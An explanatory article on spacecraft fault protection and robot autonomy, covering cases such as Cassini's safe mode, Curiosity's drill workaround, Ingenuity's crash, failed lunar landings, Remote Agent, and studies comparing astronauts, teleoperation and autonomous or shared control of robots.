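Fault protection is the software and spare hardware that deal with failures on a spacecraft. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan describes software that combines monitors and responses. Monitors compare measurements such as temperature or voltage with limits that engineers have set, and responses carry out steps that engineers have written.

A monitor may trigger a response only after several bad readings in a row. Suppose a heater has a limit of 50 degrees, and five consecutive readings above that trigger a response that switches the heater off. A single false reading of 60, caused by electrical noise, would have no effect.

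Some problems require a fast response. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn until 2017, a valve that failed to close could have raised the pressure in the tanks to a catastrophic level before the measurements reached Earth, well over an hour later.

Other responses can fix a problem without identifying it. Cassini had a timer, set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer ran out, the software treated the silence as a fault on the spacecraft. It put Cassini into a safe state and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it began swapping antennas and radio parts, pausing five to seven hours after each set of changes so that people could try to make contact. It repeated the cycle until a command got through. This method can restore contact as long as one of the combinations works.

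When no specific response fits the problem, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It turns off nonessential equipment, abandons its current commands and rotates to an angle that keeps it at a safe temperature. It also opens a link to Earth through an antenna that doesn't need to be pointed as accurately.

JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes how the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted while behind Mars. The symptoms matched none of its four earlier safe-mode events. Engineers later identified a possible cause, a cosmic ray that produced a false voltage reading for nine millionths of a second.

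### Why diagnosis stays on Earth

According to Morgan, engineers should generally program a spacecraft to respond to a failure itself only when people could not act in time or relying on them would be impractical. Even then, people remain responsible for diagnosing the failure and returning the spacecraft to normal operation.

This caution is sensible because a wrong repair can do more harm than waiting, and engineers can test a short list of fixed responses more thoroughly than software that devises its own. To keep the responses predictable, designers assume that only one fault happens at a time and treat any further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault. They usually do not require protection against design errors or operators' mistakes, although these can cause problems nobody planned for.

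Waiting often does little harm. Under NASA guidance, a spacecraft should be able to stay safe after a fault, typically for two weeks, which leaves time for many rounds of tests. On 27 February 2015, Curiosity stopped moving its arm after a brief short circuit, as it was programmed to do. The rover was expected to stay where it was for several days while engineers investigated, according to JPL's *Testing to Diagnose Power Event in Mars Rover*.

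Waiting can also mean missing an opportunity. When Cassini entered safe mode in 2010, engineers doubted it would resume full operations before it flew past Saturn's moon Titan on 11 November. But JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* notes that 53 more Titan flybys remained, and that Cassini had entered safe mode only twice in more than six years at Saturn, including this time.

Restarting the equipment does not always save the work it was doing. Wang and colleagues argue that cleared alarms are not enough to show recovery. If an experiment stops and nobody knows how warm its sample became, the instrument may work perfectly afterwards and still produce data that scientists cannot use.

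Safe mode also requires a safe state to enter. A lander that shut down its engine during descent and waited for instructions would crash, so during critical events, fault protection prioritizes finishing the event over the spacecraft's immediate safety.

### A new way to drill on Mars

Curiosity's drill originally braced two posts against a rock while a mechanism called the feed pushed the bit forward. On 30 November 2016, the feed stalled before the bit reached the rock. The rover detected the fault and stopped drilling.

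The drill already had another problem, so engineers had begun using its hammer more gently and had developed a method that only rotated the bit, according to The Planetary Society's *Curiosity's balky drill*. The failed attempt would have been the first use of that method on Mars.

Engineers tried their diagnostic tests on a rover on Earth before running them on Mars. Meanwhile, they kept Curiosity's arm and wheels still because shaking the drill might have changed the fault before they could study it, according to JPL's *Curiosity Rover Team Examining New Drill Hiatus*.

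Lin, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Diagnosis and Operational Response to an In-Flight Failure*, report that drag intermittently stopped the drill feed from moving. The feed became less reliable over the following months, and by June 2017 the team could no longer depend on it for drilling. But the engineers managed to extend it fully.

With the feed extended, the bit stuck out beyond the posts, so the posts could no longer steady the drill. The engineers decided to use the arm to push the whole drill into the rock. A sensor in the arm would normally have stopped the arm for the day if the force became too high. In the new method, the sensor's readings helped the arm correct the sideways forces that the posts used to absorb. Klein told Sky & Telescope that this was "not simple", because an arm with five directions of movement was replacing a mechanism that had only one.

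The team also needed a new way to deliver rock powder to the instruments, because the old one depended on the feed. In May 2018, they added hammering to the new drilling technique, as JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Aims to Get Its Rhythm Back* (2018) describes. Curiosity collected its first sample with the extended feed 521 sols (about 18 months) after the failure.

Curiosity had collected 15 samples of rock powder before its drill feed stalled, so most of its 49 holes have depended on a method that people invented after the fault. The rover had the arm, drill and force sensor all along, but its software could not determine that the arm might replace the feed.

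### New jobs for old tools

People also invent procedures when they aren't responding to a new failure. In February 2025, scientists wanted to use Perseverance's SHERLOC instrument to study the powder left by drilling a core. The powder came from deeper in the rock than the rover usually exposes, so radiation might have altered it less.

Maimone and colleagues explain why this was difficult. The powder formed a cone about 30 millimetres high around a hole 27 millimetres wide. SHERLOC's focusing mechanism had failed in January 2024, so the arm had to hold the instrument within about half a millimetre of the right distance. The instrument also needed a flat surface, and tilting the arm to face the side of the cone could have driven other equipment into the ground.

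The engineers realised they could flatten the powder with the contact sensor, a plate 78 millimetres wide that detects when the arm touches a surface. On 20 February, the rover pressed the plate down once over the hole and once 30 millimetres downhill, where most of the powder lay. The team then chose the target from close-up pictures, which cut the uncertainty in SHERLOC's sideways position from 27.8 to 5.4 millimetres. The rover measured the final distance itself, using a camera's autofocus. SHERLOC made its first measurement of drill cuttings on 22 February, six days after the rover drilled the core.

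Human engineers could not rescue the heat probe on InSight, a NASA lander that reached Mars in 2018. The probe, a 40-centimetre spike nicknamed the mole, was supposed to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground. It needed friction from the surrounding soil to stop it bouncing back after each stroke, but the soil clumped and left a gap around it. The mole stalled in early 2019 with its top still above the surface.

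The team lifted away the mole's support structure to see the hole, then used the scoop on the lander's arm to press on the soil. Later they pinned the mole against the side of the hole with the scoop. The mole moved down a few centimetres, then backed partly out. In 2020 they pushed on its top and got it just below the surface. In January 2021, the mole made no progress after another 500 hammer strokes, and they gave up.

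The mole still measured how well the shallow soil conducted heat, but it never got deep enough to measure the heat flowing from the planet's interior. Later that year, the same team had more success with another improvised use of the arm. They trickled sand beside a dusty solar panel, and the wind blew the grains across it and knocked off some of the dust.

### A helicopter that could not stop and wait

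The Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its movement by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Its designers expected five flights over flat, pebbly terrain, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By January 2024 it had made 71 flights and reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

There had been warning signs on Ingenuity's earlier flights. On its 70th, the helicopter crossed the widest stretch of sandy, featureless ground it had ever flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). It cut the next flight short, apparently because its navigation system had trouble with the terrain.

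Engineers planned Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January, as a brief vertical hop to check its systems. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could not find enough ground features to track. The helicopter hit the ground with too much sideways speed, probably on the slope of a sand ripple, and its rotor blades snapped. Engineers could not have intervened, because it was down within 32 seconds of takeoff and a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth.

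Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, called this the most likely of several possible explanations. He also said, at a meeting covered by SpaceNews, that steep slopes may have contributed. The risk was partly deliberate, according to an account in The Space Review, because most of the team wanted to keep testing the helicopter's limits for as long as it could fly.

When Perseverance's visual odometry failed over ground with few visible features later that year, the rover could stop, and planners worked around the problem within eight sols. Ingenuity was in mid-air and could not stop to wait for a fix. Live control might not have saved it either, because a pilot relying on the same camera would have seen the same blank sand.

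### Landing with no time for advice

Two companies' lunar landers failed to land safely in 2025. The first, Athena, was built by the American company Intuitive Machines and came down near the Moon's south pole on 6 March. It landed too fast and ended up on its side in a crater 20 metres wide, but still returned more than 400 megabytes of data, according to LROC's *IM-2 Athena Seen Obliquely*.

Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* reports the company's explanation that noise in the laser altimeter prevented accurate height readings and the low Sun cast long shadows. Athena also navigated by recognising craters, but its stored pictures came from an orbiter 100 kilometres up and did not show how the craters would look from lower down in that light. Scientific American's *Athena Lunar Lander Declared Dead on the Moon* (2025) reported that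 the company's technology chief, Tim Crain, had praised the crater tracking, but the later review listed it among the problems.

Resilience, a lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 6 June. Its laser range finder gave no height reading until it was less than half a mile above the surface, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reported. By then it could not slow down in time. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* puts its last known height at 193 metres and its speed at 42 metres a second:

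time to the surface = 193 / 42 ≈ 4.6 seconds

ispace (2025) traced the crash to the range finder's hardware and found no fault in the guidance software. An operator on Earth would have had almost no time to react, because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and communications systems add to the delay.

Other landers have successfully used terrain-relative navigation, which calculates a lander's position by matching features in its camera images to a stored map made from orbit. In February 2021, this method helped Perseverance find its position during its descent to Mars and pick a safe spot among mapped hazards. The rover landed about five metres from that spot.

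Japan's SLIM lander used craters in the same way in January 2024. About 50 metres above the Moon, it lost most of the thrust from one of its two main engines. Its software detected the problem and continued the descent on the other engine, which prevented a crash. SLIM landed within about 55 metres of its target but came to rest nose-down, with its solar panels facing away from the Sun. It generated power again when sunlight reached the panels.

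Blue Ghost, built by the American company Firefly Aerospace, also used terrain-relative navigation and steered around hazards before landing upright in March 2025. It then operated through 346 hours of lunar daylight, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026). Dinner (2026) calls the landing the first fully successful commercial Moon landing in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*. But Blue Ghost landed on a plain far from the pole, so its success does not show that its software would have handled the shadows Athena encountered.

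Kelso (2026), in *Landing is only the beginning*, argues that a lander should normally be able to survive the loss of any one sensor. Kelso is a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of a commercial lunar lander. He thinks the software should recognise a bad measurement, stop using it and navigate with the others. A second sensor offers little protection if the same conditions can disable both, as when exhaust throws up dust in the last tens of metres of the descent.

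Intuitive Machines responded by adding different types of altimeter, a speed sensor that does not depend on lighting, and a larger database of craters. ispace decided to choose its landing sensors again and test them more extensively, which it expected to raise the cost of its next two missions by up to 1.5 billion yen.

Between flights, researchers are also learning how to improve navigation for later missions. NASA's *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026) describes how a remotely piloted drone carried a NASA landing system through test manoeuvres in August 2026. ESA's *LandCam-X* (2026) describes a camera that will record a lunar descent so that engineers can recreate it on Earth and improve their software.

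### Software that diagnoses faults

NASA tried a more ambitious approach in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe that tested new technologies. Engineers let software called Remote Agent run parts of the mission for several days. They gave it goals, such as firing the ion engine and taking pictures for navigation, and it planned and carried out the steps.

One part of Remote Agent, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Ordinary fault protection links a symptom to a response, but Livingstone had a model of how each of the spacecraft's components worked and could fail. It compared the model's predicted readings with the real ones and searched for the most likely failures that would explain any difference. It then looked for commands that would restore the lost function.

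As a simplified example, suppose a thruster valve is commanded to open, but its sensor still shows it as closed. Either the valve or the sensor might have failed. If the spacecraft turns as it should, the valve must have opened and the sensor is probably wrong. If it does not turn, the valve is more likely to have failed, and the software can switch to other thrusters. Engineers do not have to write a separate rule for every combination of symptoms, but they do have to include the components and their possible failures in the model.

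Engineers tested Remote Agent by simulating four faults. It made a new plan when a camera would not switch off, reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and worked around a thruster that would not fire.

A real fault then appeared in Remote Agent itself. On the second day, it failed to turn off the ion engine because a rare timing error had left parts of the program waiting for each other indefinitely. The error had not shown up in tests on Earth, although researchers had found one of the same type in another part of the code two years before. Livingstone could diagnose the spacecraft's components, but its model did not include this software flaw. People stopped the experiment, found the cause within hours and ran a shorter test later that week, which met the remaining goals.

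In the early 2020s, NASA's ISAAC project tested whether robots could look after a space station with no crew aboard. On the International Space Station, a free-flying robot called Astrobee responded to a simulated build-up of carbon dioxide. It flew to a vent, where the software detected an object blocking the airflow. The robot requested human help instead of removing the object.

Newer research addresses more complicated failures. In work published in March 2026, Josef Biberstein and colleagues at JPL developed a simulation in which software traces a fault to a particular component and keeps the spacecraft working with reduced abilities. The simulation includes several faults at once, whereas traditional fault protection assumes one at a time. So far they have tested the software on a simulated spacecraft.

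Another method, developed at the California Institute of Technology, has a spacecraft make small test movements to find out which part has failed. The software chooses movements that avoid collisions and should produce different results depending on the failure. This is closer to how engineers diagnosed Curiosity's drill, but the software still chooses among kinds of failure that people have described.

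### From foreseen faults to new procedures

The cases below run from faults with a prepared response to problems that required a new procedure.

| What the problem required | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A response prepared for that fault | Curiosity's short circuit | The rover stopped its arm, and people investigated |
| | Resilience's range finder | The lander could not make up for the late readings and crashed |
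| A general fallback | Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's reboot | The orbiter entered safe mode, and people looked for the cause |
| A diagnosis or adjustment using known parts | Remote Agent's simulated faults | The software found ways to continue |
| | SLIM's lost thrust | The software landed on one engine, but the lander ended up nose-down |
| | ISAAC's blocked vent | The robot found the mock fault and asked for help |
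| A way to cope with conditions outside the design | Perseverance's bland ground | The rover stopped, and people changed its instructions |
| | Ingenuity's featureless sand | The helicopter crashed before anyone could help |
| | Athena's shadows and unfamiliar craters | The lander ended up on its side |
| A diagnosis of an unknown software error | Remote Agent's timing error | People found the cause within hours |
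| A new procedure | Curiosity's drill feed | People developed another way to drill |
| | Perseverance's drill cuttings | People used a contact sensor to flatten them |
| | InSight's probe | People tried several methods for almost two years and failed |

A problem's place in the table depends on what designers knew at the time. Losing a range finder is a foreseeable fault, and a lander with a suitable backup might have handled it. Long shadows and unfamiliar craters may also become routine once engineers add them to the software. A robot can therefore recover from more problems on its next mission without getting better at handling new ones. To test whether it can handle new problems, researchers would need to give it faults that its designers had not anticipated. Engineers had prepared all the faults that Remote Agent and ISAAC handled in their tests.

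## How do robots compare with people on the spot or in live control?

Astronauts on the Moon covered ground and collected rocks much faster than any robot has since. But most comparisons of people and robots involve robots that waited for instructions from Earth, so they don't show how people would compare with robots that make their own decisions. People can also control a robot live from nearby, as astronauts on the International Space Station have done with robots on Earth. Nobody has tried this at Mars, where live control would set a higher standard for autonomous robots than today's rover teams do.

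### The case for people

Crawford (2012), a planetary scientist, estimates that human missions are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient at exploring as robotic ones and only 10 to 100 times as expensive. Crawford was responding to a common view among astronomers that robots will always explore planets more efficiently than astronauts. People, Crawford argues, can make decisions on the spot, notice things they were not looking for and set up complicated equipment. The Apollo astronauts also brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil from more than 2,000 places, while three robotic Soviet Luna missions returned 0.32 kilograms from three places.

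Part of the evidence for that efficiency is a 2005 remark by Steve Squyres, who led the science team for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. He wrote that a human explorer could do most of what the rovers did in a perfect sol (Martian day) "in less than a minute". A sol has about 1,480 minutes, so Crawford takes this as a ratio of about 1,500 to 1, which includes the hours when the rovers were asleep. In an exchange of letters in Inference (2019), Crawford quotes a later remark by Squyres that two people could have done in "a good week" what the two rovers did in five and a half years, which is closer to 290 to 1. Squyres was speaking loosely both times, and neither figure is a measurement.

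Crawford also uses a survey summarised by Garvin (2004) in *The science behind the vision for U.S. space exploration*. NASA asked several dozen planetary scientists and engineers to compare people and robots on 18 skills, and they rated people higher on most. The survey lists only nine of the skills as objectively measurable, and those nine don't include decision-making and adaptability, which matter most to the argument. The results therefore show what experts thought in 2004. Garvin used the Apollo record to argue for a partnership between people and robots.

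The field experiment behind Crawford's case took place in July 2002 at Haughton, an impact crater in the Canadian Arctic. Geologists in spacesuits explored the site, as did a rover controlled from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The rover had abilities that the researchers expected of a 2015 model, including simulated artificial intelligence. Early results in *Evaluation of Human vs. Teleoperated Robotic Performance in Field Geology Tasks* (2003) implied that people would do 10 to 100 times as much work in a given time as future robots controlled from Earth. Crawford quotes the same range from *Integrated analog mission design for planetary exploration with humans and robots* (Snook, Glass and colleagues, 2007).

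Crawford treats the Haughton result as a comparison with live control and concludes that people's lead over Mars rovers must be even larger. But the Haughton researchers wrote that their estimate was for robots controlled from Earth, which on Mars means delayed control. If they had already allowed for the delay, Crawford has counted it twice.

Finally, Crawford divided the number of research papers from each programme by its days on the surface. Apollo, which spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, produced over 1,000 times as many papers per day as Spirit and Opportunity. However, the difference mostly reflects the value of bringing rocks back to laboratories, where scientists have studied them for decades. The three uncrewed Luna missions returned just 0.32 kilograms of samples, which had still led to more papers by 2012 than Spirit and Opportunity had.

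Eppler (2025), a geologist who has tested spacesuits in the field, estimates in *Scientific Exploration of the Moon* that a present-day rover would need two and a half to three months to do work that took the Apollo 15 crew about 80 minutes. The crew drove 2.3 kilometres to the edge of Hadley Rille, a long valley formed by lava, in about half an hour. They spent another 50 minutes there and described layers in the far wall, which helped scientists work out that the plain had built up from separate lava flows.

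That estimate uses the speeds of Spirit and Curiosity. Perseverance averaged 163 metres a sol on its fast drive to the delta in 2022. At that pace it would reach the rille in about 14 sols, then need several more to study the far wall. The astronauts would still be much faster, but by a smaller margin than Eppler suggests.

Mapping shows a similar gap. Spirit's team needed 564 sols to gather the data for a geological map of 2.7 square kilometres. Eppler recalls mapping areas of that size in a day or two on a university course, though without a spacesuit.

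### Distance per day

Driving distance is the easiest measure to compare because every mission recorded it. The distances below come from collectSPACE, and the time for Apollo 17 is the 75 hours its crew spent on the Moon. Lunokhod 2 was a Soviet rover that people on Earth steered using its television pictures.

| Mission | Who steered | Distance (km) | Days on the surface | Distance per day (m) |
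|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 17 (1972) | Astronauts on board | 35.7 | 3.1 | 11,400 |
| Lunokhod 2 (1973) | People on Earth, with a delay of seconds | 39 | 116 | 340 |
| Opportunity (2004–2018) | Mostly people on Earth, in daily batches | 45.16 | 5,250 | 8.6 |
| Perseverance (2021 to 11 October 2026) | Mostly its own software, between waypoints set on Earth | 45.22 | 2,061 | 22 |

The Apollo 17 crew travelled about 34 times as far per day as Lunokhod 2, 520 times as far as Perseverance and 1,300 times as far as Opportunity. These ratios do not measure how well people and software make decisions, because the missions differed in many other ways.

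The vehicle alone accounts for much of the difference. The astronauts averaged 1.6 kilometres an hour over about 22 hours outside, including their stops. Perseverance's top speed is about 0.15 kilometres an hour, so even if an astronaut had driven it for 22 hours without a break, it would have covered only about 3.3 kilometres.

Perseverance also spent only about 1.1 percent of its first 1,710 sols driving. That is 467 hours, the sum of the times Maimone and colleagues list for its different driving modes. It spent the rest on science, sampling, communication and recharging, or waiting for people. When driving was the priority, it set a record of 412 metres in one sol, which is more than Lunokhod 2 averaged per day.

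Delay helps explain why Lunokhod 2 was so much faster than Opportunity. Lunokhod 2's drivers could respond to a picture within seconds, while Opportunity's usually had to wait until the next sol. Power also limited both rovers, because they depended on sunlight. Lunokhod 2 had to shut down for about two weeks during each lunar night, so its average while it could drive was roughly twice the figure in the table.

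The Apollo 17 crew kept up their pace for only three days before they had to go home, and the oxygen in their backpacks limited each trip outside to about seven hours. Apollo also cost about 12 times as much per landing site as Curiosity. Crawford puts the whole Apollo programme at about $175 billion in 2011 dollars, or $29 billion for each of the six landings, against $2.5 billion for Curiosity.

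### Which objections hold up?

The evidence clearly supports two objections to the case for people: robots last longer and are easier to sterilise. Three other objections, about cost, better technology and the effects of delay, are partly right.

Most of the estimates are rates, so the total work done also depends on how long the astronaut or rover operates. As a simplified example, suppose an astronaut works 100 times as fast as a rover. In three days, the astronaut would do as much as the rover does in 300 days, but Curiosity has already worked on Mars for more than 14 years. A 500-day human mission would exceed that, since it would equal about 137 years of the rover's work.

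However, a crew could not explore all day. In *Robots and Humans*, a National Academies chapter from the 1990s, a US scientific committee noted that safety would limit the crew's time outside and that maintaining their base would take up much of the rest. The committee added that their quick reactions also let people make mistakes quickly.

Eppler, who supports human exploration, acknowledges that engineers cannot sterilise spacesuits well enough to keep Earth microbes out of places on Mars that might have life. Robots are the better choice there, even if they work much more slowly.

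Cost is harder to judge because it depends on who is paying, and for what. In his reply to Crawford in Inference, Michael Fumento argues that robots are cheaper and safer, and that every passenger takes up weight that could have gone to instruments. Crawford answers that governments send people into space mainly for political reasons, so science budgets have to cover only the added cost of the research. By his estimate, Apollo's science cost $2.1 billion in 2011 dollars, which is 1.2 percent of the program's total cost and less than Curiosity cost. This is a good reason for scientists to use a human mission that is going anyway, but it does not help a government decide whether to send people for the sake of science.

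In *Are Astronauts Worth Tens of Billions of Dollars in Extra Costs*, Swanson, a former astronaut, estimates that a crew of four on Mars would be at least 500 times as productive as a rover and would cost about 200 times as much. The cost figure assumes a $500 billion mission, the top of a range that starts at $100 billion, and Swanson admits that the margin of error is large. The productivity figure is based on daily rates from Apollo 17, so the comparison depends heavily on how long the crew could work.

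Robots have also improved. Fumento complained that Crawford was still relying on a table from 2004, and since then Perseverance has driven 2.5 times as far per day as Opportunity did. It also chooses most of its path and some of its laser targets. But people still decide which rocks are worth drilling and diagnose unfamiliar mechanical failures, so robots have improved much more at driving than at the skills Crawford considers most important.

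Crawford went further in Centauri Dreams' *Reasons for a Human Future in Space* (2012), arguing that robots will never be able to make decisions on the spot in the field or recognise something important that nobody expected. But robots already make limited decisions on the spot, such as which way to go around a boulder. No Mars rover has yet recognised an important surprise, but these rovers have slow processors and narrow software, so this is weak evidence about what robots can ever do.

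The objection most relevant to autonomy is that the older comparisons measured robots controlled with a delay. Spirit and Opportunity spent much of their time waiting for people on Earth to look at data and send commands. A robot that did not have to wait could close part of the gap with people without getting better at geology. In the experiment by Noe Dobrea and colleagues, Zoë collected data several times as fast when it chose most of its own stops, but the extra data did not change the final interpretation.

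### Directing robots from a space station

The 1990s committee thought people's advantages also applied to machines they controlled from nearby with little delay. It imagined astronauts on Mars, or in orbit around it, operating robots on the surface. Space agencies have since simulated this by having astronauts on the International Space Station operate robots on Earth.

In 2013 three astronauts on the International Space Station each spent about two hours operating K10, a NASA rover on a test site in California. K10 carried out sequences of survey tasks that planners had prepared and avoided hazards itself, while the astronauts supervised it over a short communications delay and stepped in when necessary. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that K10 was in use more than half of the time, that every intervention succeeded and that the astronauts'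 workload stayed low.

European researchers concentrated on the harder problem of letting the operator feel what the robot touched, in a series of experiments called METERON. According to ESA's *Rock sampling from space Analog 1* (2019), a 2015 test used a force-feedback control that moved in only one direction, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested one that moved in two the following year. ANALOG-1, in November 2019, used a hand controller that could move and rotate in every direction.

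The ANALOG-1 robot, Interact, a wheeled rover with an arm and a gripper, worked in a hangar in the Netherlands made to look like the Moon. Panzirsch, Pereira and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploring planet geology through force-feedback telemanipulation from orbit* that software cannot always handle jobs such as geological sampling in rough, dark and unfamiliar places. The astronaut Luca Parmitano therefore controlled the arm directly. In a first test, he completed the tasks in less than half of the hour allowed, according to eoPortal.

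In the main test a week later, Parmitano drove Interact along narrow paths to three sites and used it to pick up rocks, with advice from geologists in Germany. ESA's *Astronaut Luca feeling the force, to advance rover control* reports that the rover finished on schedule.

DLR (2019) reports that the delay averaged 800 milliseconds and sometimes reached three seconds, and that some data was lost. The delay complicates force feedback. When the gripper touches a rock, the operator's hand keeps pushing until the force signal arrives, and the controller may then push back after the hand has already moved. These late pushes can build on each other until the arm shakes. The ANALOG-1 software prevented this by tracking the energy passing between the controller and the arm, and damping the movement if more came out than had gone in. Parmitano was also weightless, which can make force and position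 harder to judge.

### Switching between control and delegation

Surface Avatar, a later experiment that ESA and DLR ran from 2022 to 2025, gave astronauts several robots to manage at once. In the final session, described in ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands*, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim directed four robots from the station as they worked on a mock Martian landscape in Germany: Interact, the humanoid Rollin' Justin, and two robot dogs, Spot and Bert.

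The first job was to collect sample containers and load them onto a lander. Kim had Spot find the containers and carry them to a handover station by itself. Kim then used Justin to move them to the lander, controlling it directly for some of the work and using ready-made commands for the rest. Spot watched the station and went to look for the next container once Justin had taken the previous one.

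Spot failed to grip one container, detected the failure and succeeded on its second attempt. The team had made the task difficult in order to test this ability, so Spot was recovering from a kind of mistake that the designers had expected.

The second job needed much more help from Kim. Interact carried Bert to a cave, where a boulder blocked the entrance. Kim used Interact's arm to move the boulder and set Bert down. Bert then reported a damaged leg, a simulated fault, and Kim had to retrain its method of walking before it could enter the cave.

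Kim could switch between a robot's own view, for controlling it by hand, and an overhead map, inspired by strategy video games, for giving tasks to several robots. In earlier sessions, a person had to control Interact and similar robots throughout, but in this one two robots could move at the same time.

In this session, Kim delegated searching and carrying to the robots and stepped in for unusual handling and the damaged leg. The experiment showed that one person can run a mixed team of robots this way. We cannot tell from ESA's account how much Kim added, because it gives no completion times or success rates and no comparison with a distant team or with robots working alone.

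### Why an operator in Mars orbit would be harder to match

An operator orbiting Mars would have a much shorter delay than a team on Earth. A spacecraft about 17,000 kilometres up can stay above the same part of the planet, and a radio signal would travel from there to the surface and back in about 0.11 seconds. Communications equipment would add to the delay, as it did on the space station, but the operator could still act, see the result and try again many times an hour instead of once a sol.

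The shorter delay would remove several advantages that a rover's onboard software has today. An operator in orbit could choose a laser target as soon as the pictures arrived, as AEGIS does now, or use the time left when a drive ended early, as the On Board Planner does. A drill slip might delay work by minutes instead of sols.

Driving on easy ground would gain least from live control. AutoNav averages about 93 metres an hour and the rover's top speed is about 150, so a human driver could go at most about 60 percent faster in the same vehicle. An operator might help more on steep or sandy slopes, where AutoNav often cannot find a path and each failed attempt now delays the rover by at least a sol.

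The operator would still depend on the robot's cameras and arm, and would have fewer specialists nearby than the team on Earth has. Parmitano could discuss rocks with geologists during ANALOG-1, but an astronaut at Mars would wait 6 to 44 minutes for a reply from Earth, plus the time the experts took to answer.

People in orbit could also use the robot's autonomy, as Kim did with Spot. Better software would let them delegate more of the routine work and focus on the difficult parts. To match them, an autonomous robot would have to do as well as a person who has the same software and can take over whenever it performs poorly.

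## When the same robot is run both ways on Earth, which does better?

Whether a robot does better alone or under human control depends mostly on how closely the task matches what its designers prepared it for. In recent laboratory tests, autonomous robots beat human operators at drilling and fastening under the right conditions, but did much worse than them when something blocked the robots' view or the objects were unfamiliar. Sharing control between a person and the software often worked better than one or both of them working alone.

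These tests use the same robot and change only how it is controlled. This avoids a weakness of comparisons between astronauts and rovers, which also compare a fast vehicle with a slow one.

### A close race in a warehouse

Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse*, removed the sensors from four wheeled robots. A central computer tracked them in video from 30 fixed cameras, planned their routes and sent steering commands over Wi-Fi. One robot then drove between two fixed points and back, sometimes under the software and sometimes under a person using the camera feeds. These are the times for each run:

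| Other robots moving nearby | Software (seconds) | Person (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110.5, 110.6, 111.4 | 109.2 |
| Two | 116.2, 124.0, 113.0 | 110.8, 117.1, 111.1 |

The paper reports that the software was 5.1 percent slower on average when the robot was alone, or 1.5 percent slower without planning time. The robot waited two seconds before each leg so the software could plan. According to the paper, the listed times include those waits, but they give a gap of only 1.5 percent. Getting 5.1 percent requires adding another four seconds.

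The person drove the empty route only once, so the gap there means little. With two other robots around, the software was 4.2 percent slower than the person and its times varied more, but three runs each are too few to show which is better. The software had a clearer advantage in driving several robots at once, which the researchers found too demanding for one operator.

In a separate 45-minute test, the four robots completed 76 trips and covered 1.3 kilometres, but people still had to intervene four times, or about once every 325 metres. Two robots collided with something after failing to follow a tight curve, and the software lost track of a robot twice.

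### Drilling, brackets and screws

Handling tools produced much larger differences. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot to install brackets on a mock building front. Ten people who had never controlled a robot through a virtual-reality headset each made ten recorded attempts at each task by remote control and ten in a semi-automatic mode. In the semi-automatic mode, the operator chose the target and moved the arm roughly into place, and the robot made the precise movements. The robot also made 100 attempts at each task automatically.

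| Task | Remote control | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Driving a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The automatic mode was also fastest, taking 15 seconds to drill a hole, compared with 39 in semi-automatic mode and 93 under remote control. But it was mostly scripted. Engineers had written the steps and marked the targets beforehand, and the robot used its camera only to find each mark and line up the drill.

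The task was also unusually hard for beginners. The arm had to swing all the way round between picking up a part and fixing it to the wall, and most bracket attempts under remote control failed because of that movement. An experienced operator might have done far better.

Chen and colleagues then disturbed the drilling test by covering part of the view:

| Share of the view covered | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
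|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| 25% | 81% | 91% |
| 50% | 77% | 56% |
| 75% | 73% | 33% |

The automatic mode lost its lead when between a quarter and a half of the target object was covered. It also fell to 42 percent when other objects kept moving through the workspace, compared with 74 percent for semi-automatic control. Operators could reinterpret the scene, correct the arm's position and restart the automatic step, while the automatic mode continued its fixed sequence. The researchers did not repeat full remote control under these conditions.

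A further test handed the drilling steps to the operator one at a time. Success fell from 96 percent to 92 percent when the person chose the target, and to 88 percent when they also moved the arm towards it. The drops were larger when the person also had to line up the drill at the right angle, which lowered success to 72 percent, and then do the drilling, which lowered it to 58 percent.

### Correcting a robot that learned from examples

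A robot that has learned its movements from examples can attempt tasks that nobody scripted, but it often fails when the scene differs from those in its training. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether occasional corrections from a person could help such a robot succeed. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

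Thirteen people used a gamepad and a webcam view to make a real robot arm stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They tried each task three times under remote control and three times under each of three ways of sharing control:

| Control | Success | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blend | 64.3% | 45% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 67.2% | 43% |
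| Person takes over at will | 77.4% | 44% |

In all three shared modes, the robot acts alone until the person touches the controls. The equal blend then averages the two commands. This works badly when the robot is heading for the wrong object, because a person who pushes left as fast as the robot pushes right only stops the arm. In a simulated version of the study, the equal blend did no better than remote control, at 44 percent.

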